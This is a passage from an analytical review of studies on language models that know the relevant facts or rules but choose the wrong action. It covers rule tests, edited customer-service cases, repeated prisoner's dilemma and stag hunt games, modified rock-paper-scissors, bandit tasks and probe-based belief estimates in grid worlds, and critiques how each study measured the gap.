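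Li and colleagues asked each model for the action given the full record, and again given only a plain list of the eight facts. They also asked about the relevant facts separately, then added the model's own answers to the record and asked for the action again.

| System | Full record | Facts alone | Record plus the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
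| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2% | 100% | 93.7% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 100% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8% | 100% | 93.1% |

The first four systems could find nearly all the facts in the record and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but they lost between 20 and 45 points when they had to do both at once. DeepSeek-R1 had similar trouble with invented names in planning tasks.

Not all fast systems show this loss. Gemma chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the full record, and four other systems scored between 95% and 98%. Three more had trouble even with the facts alone, so they also failed to apply the rules.

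The errors also differed in kind. In 125 of its 251 errors, JEV skipped an earlier rule for a later one whose condition also held. In 103 it acted on a distractor, and in 23 it used the default when a rule applied. Moving the relevant evidence to the end of the record raised JEV's score by about 8 points. Removing the distractors raised it by about the same amount, but raised Clef's by 33 points. Clef's result is closer to what happens when a model falls back on a default rule, because in both cases the model follows something familiar or plausible instead of the stated procedure.

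Adding the distractor facts in the same format lowered JEV's score to 75.1%, so extra text can't explain the gains from the added answers. The most effective fix was a short program that applied the rules to the model's factual answers. It chose the right action 99.6% of the time with JEV's answers and 98.7% of the time with Qwen3.8-27B's. This confirms that the answers contained the information needed to choose the action, but it isn't new evidence of how well the models can decide, because the program made the choice.

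GPT-6.1 shows the opposite pattern. It made 86 errors from the full record, and it had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of them. Adding its own answers barely helped, because they repeated its misreadings. So in the situations built to support the diagnosis, GPT-6.1 had at least one fact wrong in most of its errors, while the larger test suggests that it nearly always reads correctly and acts wrongly. The two sets of situations differ in many ways, but I trust the constructed ones more on this point.

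Other researchers have found that models can fail to combine known facts when answering questions. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), models received the relevant facts in the prompt, but when they answered every sub-question correctly, they still got the combined question wrong 88.9% of the time. Reasoning seems to help. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model of about the same generation, on examples where each could do every step separately. GPT-4o failed the full task in 49% of them and o4-mini in 18%.

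Grading errors inflate some of these gaps. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for the same failure in mathematics and found that 22% to 29% of the apparent cases, depending on the model, came from problems with grading or answer format.

### Knowing the facts without knowing what to do next

Supplying the facts helped much less on ordinary situations. When Li and colleagues supplied the right answers to all the factual questions in 2,783 situations from the larger test, most fast systems improved by only 3 to 7 points. The facts in those questions often weren't enough to determine the action.

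The researchers ran a follow-up on 644 household situations to find out what was missing. They worked out everything a planner would need, including where the agent had last seen each useful object and which places it had not yet visited. Adding these facts raised JEV's score by 5.3 points, from 71.6%. Adding only the next *sub-goal*, such as "fetch a needed object" or "go to the destination", raised it by 16.3 points.

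When asked for the next sub-goal, JEV gave the right one in 66.8% of situations. In 41% of its errors, it had every fact right but named the wrong sub-goal, which looks like a failure of planning. In another 37%, it had the facts and the sub-goal right but chose an action that didn't serve the sub-goal. Those cases are closer to a failure of goal pursuit, although picking the wrong object for the right sub-goal would look the same.

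JEV also did worse in long searches. When the agent still had to find something, JEV's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% once the record was longer than seven steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the hard part is keeping track of the places already searched. But when they asked JEV directly whether the agent had been to a particular place, it was right 99.7% of the time over 14,104 questions. JEV could evidently recover this information from the record but often didn't use it when choosing where to go. A list of visited boards might also help less than hoped in the sliding puzzle.

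A summary of true facts can even lower accuracy. When the agent had seen one needed object but not another, listing the unvisited places led Gemma to search when it should have fetched the object the agent had already seen. Its accuracy in these situations fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

A model can fail the sub-goal question and still do the task well. GPT-6.1 answered the question correctly only 35.2% of the time but chose the right action in 95.3% of the same situations. It apparently doesn't divide the task into the steps the researchers had in mind. Such results are a reason to try a check on models that succeed at the task as well as on those that fail.

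All of these are single choices. Over a longer task, correct beliefs can lead to a different kind of mistake. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had agents order supplies over 26 simulated weeks and graded their written assessments separately from their orders. The two weakest models ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had diagnosed the problem correctly, but they seem to have overreacted, which cost more than the losses they prevented. Researchers can also estimate what a model believes from its internal activity, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does in grid worlds.

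### A changed rule and a changed record

Two smaller parts of Li and colleagues' study come closest to a game with a changed rule, and their results point in different directions.

The first uses cooking games, where players follow a recipe by choosing the right ingredients and tools. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing models, gives the usual rules. Players grill on the barbecue, fry on the stove and roast in the oven, and they lose the game if they cook something the wrong way. Li and colleagues wrote versions of the games and said in the descriptions that the cooking rules differed from the usual ones. Clef followed the stated rules in 99.3% of situations, Qwen3.8-27B in 96.3%, JEV in 93.3% and Gemma in 90.3%. A second set of games gave the same results.

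These models can clearly follow a stated change. But as in atomic chess, the average may include many situations where both sets of rules call for the same action, such as walking to the kitchen. A separate score for situations where the rules call for different actions would be much more informative, and a score under the usual rules in matching situations would also help. Gemma's accuracy was only 73.2% on another set of 600 cooking situations, so difficulty varies a lot between sets.

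One small system, Kev-9B, followed the changed rules in 83.0% of situations but never answered all the questions about them correctly. Either it understood the rules better than its answers suggest, or many of the actions didn't depend on the rules.

The second part takes cases from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, and changes a fact in the record while keeping the policy the same. Under the retail policy, an agent may cancel an order only while its status is "pending", and may accept a return only once the status is "delivered". If a customer no longer wants a lamp and the order is pending, the agent should cancel the order. If a researcher changes the status to "delivered", the agent should start a return instead.

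Li and colleagues compared cases in 83 sets of three. Each set had an original case, an edited version in which the right action changed, and an edited version in which it stayed the same. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited cases correctly, but often chose the same action as before the edit.

| System | Changed its action after a relevant edit |
|---|---|
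| Clef-27B | 22% |
| Torchcast-27B | 40% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 41% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% |
| Eikos-27B | 72% |

OpenAI Decisions answered 99.5% of the factual questions correctly, and the other systems in the table answered all of them correctly. With 83 cases, each percentage could be off by about ten points, but even Eikos-27B kept its old action in more than a quarter of the cases. These systems do respond to some edits. Clef changed its action in more than 90% of household cases when the researchers moved an object it needed.

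The factual questions covered the record's fields and whether the policy allowed an action. A model might therefore answer that a cancellation isn't allowed and then cancel the order, like the models that refuted a move in atomic chess and played it anyway. The totals don't show how often that happened.

There are other possible explanations. Each case starts from an existing conversation, which may still point to the old action after the edit, for example when the customer has just confirmed a cancellation. These percentages may overstate how often the models adapted correctly, because a model can change its action and still choose the wrong one. Some policies are also unclear. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench depend on rules that allow more than one defensible action. The retail tasks did not have this problem, so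 separate results for airline and retail cases would show how much ambiguity contributes.

Whether a change is announced may matter more than whether it affects a rule or a fact. Models tended to follow the changed rule in the cooking games, where they were told outright that something was unusual, and to miss the changed facts in the edited records, which contained no sign of a change. The cooking rule also leads almost directly to an action, whereas a customer-service agent has to combine one field with a long policy and a conversation. Some systems lost considerable accuracy at that step in the constructed procedures.

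Models can fail to follow even a clearly stated change when it conflicts with the ordinary meaning of a word. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave fast systems decisions with two options named "yes" and "no", each with a written definition, and then swapped the definitions. A model that follows the definitions should switch its answer from one word to the other. JEV instead chose the opposite definition in 32.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% when the options were called 0 and 1. For Laya, a smaller system, the rates were 76.9% and 6.5%.

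Sun and colleagues didn't use a comprehension check, but the neutral names partly serve the same purpose. When the names carried no meaning of their own, the models could usually handle the swapped definitions. Alam's test with invented tags showed the same for reversed winning and losing.

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested JEV and seven open models on a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changes without warning and the player has to infer the new one from feedback. They scored between 25% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. That task tests learning a rule as well as following it, so it can't show why the models missed the edited records. A direct test would take the same customer-service cases and add one sentence to half of them saying which field had changed. If the models then chose the right action, their earlier errors would have come from not recognizing that the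 changed fact mattered. If they still kept the old action, the problem would be in applying the policy or abandoning the earlier plan.

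## Quiz questions and changed payoffs in repeated games

When two players move at the same time, the best move can depend on what the other player chooses. A model may understand every rule and still score badly because it predicted its opponent's move wrongly, or because its choices served a goal other than points. Repeating the game over many rounds gives the model a record of the opponent's moves to predict from.

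### How a changed payoff changes the best move

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used these payoffs, with the model's points first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
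| Model defects | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a single round, the model gets more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. But if both players defect, they get 2 points each when they could have had 4.

The researchers made the changed game by swapping the 4s and the 6s. This produces a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
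|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q*. The model's expected points in one round are:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* | 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 5*q* |
| Defect | 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q* | 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q* |

If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma earns an expected 1 + *q* points more than cooperating, so it is always better. In the stag hunt, cooperating is better only if *q* is above 1/3. The new payoffs also make the task harder, because the model now has to predict whether its opponent will cooperate.

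In a repeated default game, too, a model that cooperates hasn't necessarily misunderstood the payoffs, because cooperating may persuade the opponent to cooperate later. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that defecting can still be the best choice, especially if a player knows the number of rounds and that the other player will always cooperate.

### A quiz on the rules and the record

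Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, quizzed Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 on the prisoner's dilemma before judging how they played it. All three models are long out of date.

| Subject | What the questions asked |
|---|---|
| Rules | The lowest and highest payoff, the allowed actions, and the payoff for a given pair of actions |
| Record of play | The current round, and what a player did and earned in a given past round |
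| Current state | How often a player had chosen each action, and the player's total points |

The researchers asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games against a random opponent. Accuracy on most questions was between 80% and 100%.

They used the answers to improve the prompt. An early version gave no running totals, and Llama 2 did badly on the questions that required calculating them. Its answers were nearly perfect once the prompt included the totals, but it could then simply copy them from the prompt. The quiz was part of preparing the prompt, so it can't show whether a model misunderstood something when it made a particular bad move.

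Fontana and colleagues also kept the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 throughout. A model could have learned these from other descriptions of the game and answered the payoff questions without using the payoffs given in the prompt.

The quiz covered the opponent's past moves but not its next one, and it left some odd behavior unexplained. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defecting within about ten rounds. When its prompt included the whole record, it then gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50, earning one point less per round than if it had defected. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting, so the researchers used that setting for the main games. They suggest that Llama 2 favored the more positive action and had trouble using long prompts.

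Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with opponents that sometimes defected at random, but almost always cooperated with one that never defected. Defecting against that opponent would have earned two more points per round. Llama 3 could have known the payoffs and still cooperated, perhaps because it expected retaliation or because it favored returning cooperation.

### The stag hunt results

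Georgousis and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. They ran two of the Claude models both with and without extended thinking. All of these models are now well behind the best ones. Each game had 16 rounds, and the model played against another copy of itself or a simple program. The researchers usually ran five games per condition, or two when a model chose each move by majority vote among several answers.

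They measured total points, cooperation rate, points per token of text, the share of invalid moves and a score called "opponent comprehension". None of these involves asking a model about the payoffs.

These are results for models playing against copies of themselves, with a prompt that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Points, prisoner's dilemma | Points, stag hunt | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, stag hunt |
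|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 | 68.0 | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 | 10% | 20% |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 66.2 | 80% | 70% |

A model can score 96 without noticing the new incentives, by cooperating in every round of both games as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 did. The score is therefore weaker evidence that a model responded to those incentives than Georgousis and colleagues take it to be. Claude Sonnet 4's results are better evidence because it changed what it did, although its stag hunt scores varied widely between games.

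Most results against the programs are hard to compare because the programs' behavior changed along with the payoffs. Two of them choose the best reply to the model's latest or most frequent move. In the prisoner's dilemma that reply is always to defect, but in the stag hunt they answer cooperation with cooperation. A third plays a single-round *equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it seems to have cooperated at random a third of the time. Every strategy then has the same expected total, 42.7 points, so the models' average of 43 with the direct prompt can't show whether they understood the game.

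The remaining program alternates between defecting and cooperating whatever the payoffs are, so we can calculate what simple strategies would earn against it and compare that with what the models earned.

| Player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 64 | 48 |
| Always cooperates | 40 | 56 |
| Always makes the same move as the program | 48 | 64 |
| Always makes the opposite move | 56 | 40 |
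| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 63.4 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.2 | 51.2 |
| Mistral Large, one majority-vote version | 56.0 | 40.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model can earn the full 64 points by always defecting, even if it doesn't recognize the opponent's pattern. In the stag hunt, it has to predict each of the opponent's moves to earn the maximum. None of the 48 combinations of model and prompt averaged more than 58 points in the stag hunt, and most earned less than a player that always cooperates.

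DeepSeek R1's scores are close to those of a player that defects throughout both games. Mistral Large's scores match those of a player that always makes the opposite move to the program's, as happens when a player copies the program's previous move. Playing this way earns a respectable 56 points under the old payoffs but the lowest possible score under the new ones, so a model's score can fall sharply without any change in its behavior.

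### A comprehension score without a question

The "opponent comprehension" score is the earliest round from which the model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. Lower scores are supposed to mean that the model understood its opponent sooner.

A player that always defects never earns less than its opponent in either game, so it gets the best possible score without understanding the game. In one majority-vote version of the stag hunt, DeepSeek R1 got this perfect score against a copy of itself but earned 34 of a possible 96 points. A model that understood the payoffs and a cooperative opponent would have earned far more points.

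Georgousis and colleagues also tested new names for the actions, replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with "stag" and "hare". In the first version of their paper, the results for new names alone and for new names with new payoffs appear to be swapped. The results labeled as names alone show models earning 96 points each by cooperating for 16 rounds, but the original payoffs would give them 64.

Swapping the two sets of results removes this contradiction. After the swap, the new names alone make no difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score against itself, but lower Mistral Large's from 61.4 to 52.6. The swap also removes the paper's puzzling finding that models adapted to new payoffs but returned to their old behavior when the names changed as well.

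### Rock-paper-scissors with different winners

In the ordinary game, a win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1. The table shows the points for the player choosing the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player who chooses each move a third of the time can't be exploited. Georgousis and colleagues changed this by tripling the points when Rock meets Paper. If the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the expected points become:

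- Rock: *s* − 3*p*
- Paper: 3*r* − *s*
- Scissors: *p* − *r*

For none of these to earn a profit, all three must equal zero, so *r* = *p* and *s* = 3*r*. The safe mixture is therefore 20% Rock, 20% Paper and 60% Scissors, which is surprising because the points for Scissors didn't change. Georgousis and colleagues planned to treat a shift toward the higher-reward moves as a sign of adaptation, but a player using the safe mixture chooses Paper less often than before, even though Paper can now win 3 points.

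Paper is still the best reply to an opponent who hasn't adjusted and plays each move a third of the time. It earns an average of 2/3 of a point per round, so the right choice again depends on how the player expects the opponent to play.

In another version, the researchers reversed the winners, so Rock beats Paper, Paper beats Scissors and Scissors beats Rock. The clearest results come from 24-round games against a program that cycles through the three moves. Random play would average zero.

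| Player | Ordinary game | Tripled points | Reversed winners | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 24 | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | 35.0 | −12.4 | −13.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step by step | 19.6 | 34.6 | 18.4 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 14.8 | 15.2 | −7.4 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.3, step by step | 19.0 | 37.0 | −8.2 | −8.8 |

Georgousis and colleagues conclude that changed payoffs expose more weaknesses than changed labels. But against this program, reversing the winners did much more damage than tripling the points, which makes sense because tripling the points doesn't change which move beats Rock.

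Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost without the step-by-step prompt but won by a large margin with it, even though the description of the rules was the same. The description was therefore clear enough for the model to follow when asked to reason. Without that request, it probably relied on what wins in the ordinary game, much as the models in the atomic chess test played moves suited to ordinary chess.

Mistral Large had the most extreme result. In one majority-vote version, it won every round of the ordinary game, scoring 24, but lost every round with both changes, scoring −40. The same sequence of moves could produce both scores. The model may have predicted the program's moves correctly but responded with the moves that won under the old rule, or it may have followed a fixed cycle. Asking "Your opponent plays Rock. Which move beats it?" would have shown whether it knew the new rule. The answer is Paper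 in the ordinary game and Scissors in the reversed one.

### Payoffs, opponents and other aims

A similar question would have helped with the stag hunt: "If the other player cooperates, which move earns you more points?" The correct answer is "defect" under the old payoffs and "cooperate" under the new ones. Asking about an opponent who defects would not show which payoffs the model was using, because defecting is the better reply in both games.

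If DeepSeek R1 had answered the quiz questions correctly, misreading the payoffs could not easily explain why it kept defecting. It might still have misjudged its opponent, an alternating program that cooperates half the time. Defecting is sensible for a player who expects cooperation less than a third of the time. For this reason, *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) separates beliefs about the opponent from the evaluation of actions and the final choice.

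Researchers can ask the model to predict the opponent's next move before it chooses its own, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, or they can supply the prediction. One prompt in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) includes the opponent's expected move and an instruction to compare the results of the model's own options. Neither step is needed if the model makes repeated choices without an opponent.

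If a model defects even though it knows that the opponent will cooperate and that cooperating earns more, it may be following a habit, or it may be trying to beat the opponent instead of earning as many points as possible. In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 6, but leaves the opponent with only 1. The prompt told models to maximize their points, but it also described the game as "against" other players, which may have encouraged rivalry.

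Fairness or friendliness would have the opposite effect, increasing cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates from earlier published results that describing a game as sharing between friends raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with a business description, even though the payoffs were the same. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found that several models cooperated more than 80% of the time when their partners changed between rounds, compared with 28.5% for people. Players have less reason to cooperate for a later reward when partners change, but the models may not have taken that into account.

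A preference can also hide a correct reading of the payoffs. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model's standing tendency toward an action, *α*, from its sensitivity to payoffs, *λ*. Applied to cooperation, the relationship is:

log-odds of cooperating = *α* + *λ* × (expected points from cooperating − expected points from defecting)

If the opponent chooses at random, cooperating earns 1.5 points less than defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.5 points more in the stag hunt. The table compares two made-up models that are equally sensitive to payoffs, with *λ* = 1:

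| Standing tendency | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None (*α* = 0) | 18% | 62% |
| Strongly cooperative (*α* = 3) | 82% | 97% |

The cooperative model changes its behavior much less, although it understands the new payoffs just as well. Measuring both quantities requires games with several payoff gaps, and a wrong assumption about what the model expects from its opponent would distort the estimates.

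Another control is to multiply every payoff by the same number, which leaves the best replies unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) does this with the prisoner's dilemma. Its checks on the game records confirm that the payoffs worked as intended, but the paper says they don't establish whether the models understood the dilemma.

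## Knowing and acting in a bandit task and a grid world

In the stag hunt, a bad move could come from a wrong guess about the opponent, and nobody asked the models what they expected. Two other studies use tasks without an opponent and measure what a model knows and what it does in the same decision. One has the model write out a calculation before each choice, and the other estimates the model's beliefs from its internal activity.

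### Buttons with unknown rewards

In a *bandit task*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a player repeatedly chooses among options without knowing their average rewards. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026), the options were colored buttons. Each press gave a random reward around that button's fixed average, and the model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could. A player who always presses the best button so far may miss a better one, but trying other buttons uses up presses.

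The *upper-confidence-bound* rule, or UCB, deals with this by adding a bonus to the average reward of buttons the player knows little about:

UCB value = average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The player then presses the button with the highest value. In this made-up example, the player has pressed ten times:

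| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Blue | 2 | 0.30 | 1.52 | 1.82 |
| Yellow | 0 | None yet | Infinite | Infinite |

The rule picks yellow. Without a yellow button it would pick blue, although red has paid more on average.

Schmied and colleagues told Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model to write down the UCB rule, calculate the values and choose accordingly. It played 64 bandits, making 3,200 choices in total. The researchers counted its calculation as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, even if the numbers were slightly off. They called a choice "best" if it had the highest true UCB value, and "greedy" if it had the highest value only among the buttons already tried.

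| Share of all choices | Greedy | Best | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Working wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

According to this table, the model's working was correct for about 90% of choices, although the paper's text gives 87% in one place and 89% in another. When its working was correct, the model made the best choice only 24% of the time and the greedy choice 64% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this a *knowing-doing gap*, a term from earlier studies of models in games.

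Mistakes in the model's working explain very little of its poor play. The model did worse after wrong working, making the best choice 6% of the time. But if it had always acted as it did after correct working, it would have made the best choice only 24% of the time, up from 22%.

### The same mistake, counted many times

A greedy choice can differ from the best one only while some button remains untried. Once the player has pressed every button, the highest value among the tried buttons is also the highest overall. So every greedy choice in the table was a failure to try a new button.

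The working is also easier to get right in these situations, because the model only has to give an untried button an infinite value, so the 90% doesn't show that it could calculate the other values accurately.

A single habit can produce most of the choices counted in such a table. If a model tries six of ten buttons and then follows the UCB rule among those six for the rest of the game, it makes 6 best choices and 44 greedy ones. The 3,200 choices are therefore much weaker evidence than 3,200 separate tests would be. In games with ten buttons and no instruction to use UCB, Gemma2 27B tended to stop exploring early, after trying about 65% of the buttons.

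In one answer printed in the paper, the model had pressed only blue and green in its first eleven presses. It gave blue a value of 1.17 (the correct value is 1.58), green 1.47 (correct value 1.62) and the untried buttons infinity, adding that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. The scoring covers only the values, so this working counts as correct even though it names the wrong button. In atomic chess, by contrast, the models reached the right conclusion about a move before playing it.

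The model may not have understood that infinity is greater than 1.47, or it may have put off exploring. Schmied and colleagues tried adding to the prompt that buttons with infinite values always come first, and report similar results. That makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, though they give no numbers for these early tests. Scoring the button the model names as highest separately from the button it presses would show how often the mistake happens before the action.

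Making the models press every button once at the start greatly improved their results in the ordinary bandit task. In the first version of the paper, from April 2025, Schmied and colleagues report that Gemma2 27B then played almost as well as the UCB rule. It could evidently use the rewards it had seen, so its main weakness was exploration.

### What further training changed

Schmied and colleagues also used *reinforcement learning* to train the two smaller Gemma2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models played the task, and the training strengthened the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards.

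With ten buttons, the smallest model tried about 40% of them before training, and training raised this by 12 percentage points. The model also became less likely to repeat the button that appeared most often in its record. When the record contained at most ten repetitions, the share of such choices fell from 70% to 35%. Both models generally lost less reward after training, but the 9-billion-parameter model did better without training in at least one setting. The researchers suggest that 50 presses may be too few for extra exploration to increase the total reward.

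Training helped in tic-tac-toe too. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the smallest model's average score against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Without a list of legal moves in the prompt, the average reached only 0.45.

According to the paper's abstract, training narrows the knowing-doing gap. More exploration should have that effect, but the paper has no table comparing the gap before and after training. Only the 27-billion-parameter model was given the UCB test, because the smaller models struggled with the calculation, and only the smaller models received the training, so no model had both.

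Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *PaperGuide*, but for a different kind of training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. They then gave the original and trained models the UCB test with three buttons.

| | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Correct working, right button | 5.7% | 8.3% |
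| Correct working, wrong button | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Right button when the working was correct | 41.6% | 50.3% |

In the last row, the model knew the answer but pressed the wrong button in 8% of all choices, about as often as before. Wang and colleagues take this row as evidence of a smaller gap, but the change came from the model getting both right more often. The low rate of correct working is also a problem, since naming one of three buttons at random would be right a third of the time. Much of the working may have been incomplete or unreadable, in which case the test measured little of what the models knew.

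### Estimating beliefs and preferences in a grid

Asking a model to write out a calculation may change how it acts. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* avoids this by estimating beliefs from the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The model had to fetch a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine text grid. Before each move, it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves. The study covers 3,194 moves from 200 runs.

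The researchers trained *probes*, small programs that use the model's internal activity to predict the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. A probe gives probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 40% chance that it is in the next. The researchers treat these probabilities as the model's beliefs. They took one reading before the model reasoned and another just after. At the first reading, they also forced the model to choose a move immediately.

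The researchers estimated preferences by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backward from an agent's moves to the values that would best explain them. Each state of the grid gets a value, and the probability of a move is proportional to *e* raised to the value of the state it leads to. For example, if the four moves lead to states with values of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their predicted probabilities are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The researchers adjusted the values until these predictions fit the model's moves as well as possible.

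### Splitting the loss from a poor move

With beliefs and values in hand, the researchers could split the expected loss from a move into two parts. In this made-up example, the probe gives a 60% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 40% chance that it is in cell B. The table shows how much each move is worth:

| Move | In cell A | In cell B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
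| Right | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Left | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Down | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Suppose the model moves left when, given its belief, it should have moved up. It loses 6.0 − 2.4 = 3.6. This part of the loss is the *belief-action gap*.

An agent that knew its position would move up in cell A and right in cell B, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Uncertainty about position therefore accounts for 9.2 − 6.0 = 3.2 of the loss, whichever move the model makes. The total loss is 6.8, but it would have been 3.2 if the model had moved up.

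The measured averages over all moves were:

| Source of the loss | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against the estimated belief | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs were less precise. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so a loss of 0.1 may not mean the same in both. Comparing proportions avoids this problem. Acting against the belief accounted for 69% of the loss before reasoning and 46% after it. In states left out of the probes' training data, this share fell from 45% to 30%, although the total loss there barely changed.

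The rise in uncertainty is harder to interpret because the grid stayed in the prompt. In unseen states, the probe's best guess was within one step of the agent's true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it. The model may have become less sure of the agent's position, or the probe may have become worse at reading that position from the model's activity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues found a similar decline with the same model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They suggest that the model's activity shifts during reasoning from describing the surroundings to selecting the next move.

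### A confident mistake costs nothing

The split does not compare the belief with the agent's actual position. Suppose the agent in the example is in cell B, but the probe is certain that it is in cell A. Moving up then has no loss of either kind, although it is worth 0 and moving right would have been worth 8. So a model can misread the grid with complete confidence and still show no loss. To guard against this, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 2,465 moves where every probe was right both before and after reasoning, and found the same pattern.

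Arghal and colleagues looked for such misreadings directly. They used probes to reconstruct the model's map of each grid and checked whether its wrong moves would have been right on that map. On average, 57.9% would have been, which suggests that many errors came from a faulty picture of the grid. Some of that agreement must be chance, though, since some wrong moves would also be right on a random map. Overall, more of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid (about 87%) than on the reconstructed maps (82.5%). Repeating the test with maps taken from unrelated moves would show how much of the 57.9% to expect by chance.

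### How far to trust the inferred preferences

A quiz can show whether a model knows a fact. The split also estimates how much an uncertain fact matters to the next move, and it accounts for the model's apparent preferences. In the repeated games, knowing those preferences would have helped distinguish a misread payoff from a preference for cooperation.

But the inferred preferences describe this model poorly. In states left out of the fitting, they predicted 45.2% of its moves after reasoning and only 29.2% before reasoning. Guessing randomly among the four moves would get 25%, and always predicting the most common direction might have matched the 29.2%. A move that goes against these preferences may therefore show only that the estimate is wrong.

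The method also assumes that the agent knows where it is when it moves. If it has misread its position, its inferred preferences will reflect that error. The method also infers the preferences from the same moves they are supposed to explain. If a model often walked into a certain wall and so stayed in the same cell, the fitted value of that cell would rise, and walking into the wall would look like a sensible choice.

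The method works much better on orderly behavior. In a separate grid with four rooms, it predicted 96.0% of a planning program's moves and 45.4% of the model's. The researchers conclude that the model's internal activity supports better choices than the model makes. Ties could explain part of the difference. When two moves are equally good, a planner that always takes the same one is easy to predict, while a model that varies between them is harder to predict but plays no worse.

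The researchers say that their measures do not identify the cause of each failure. The measures separate the information a probe can find from how well the model's moves fit that information, but a model does not necessarily use everything a probe can find.

### Walking into a wall

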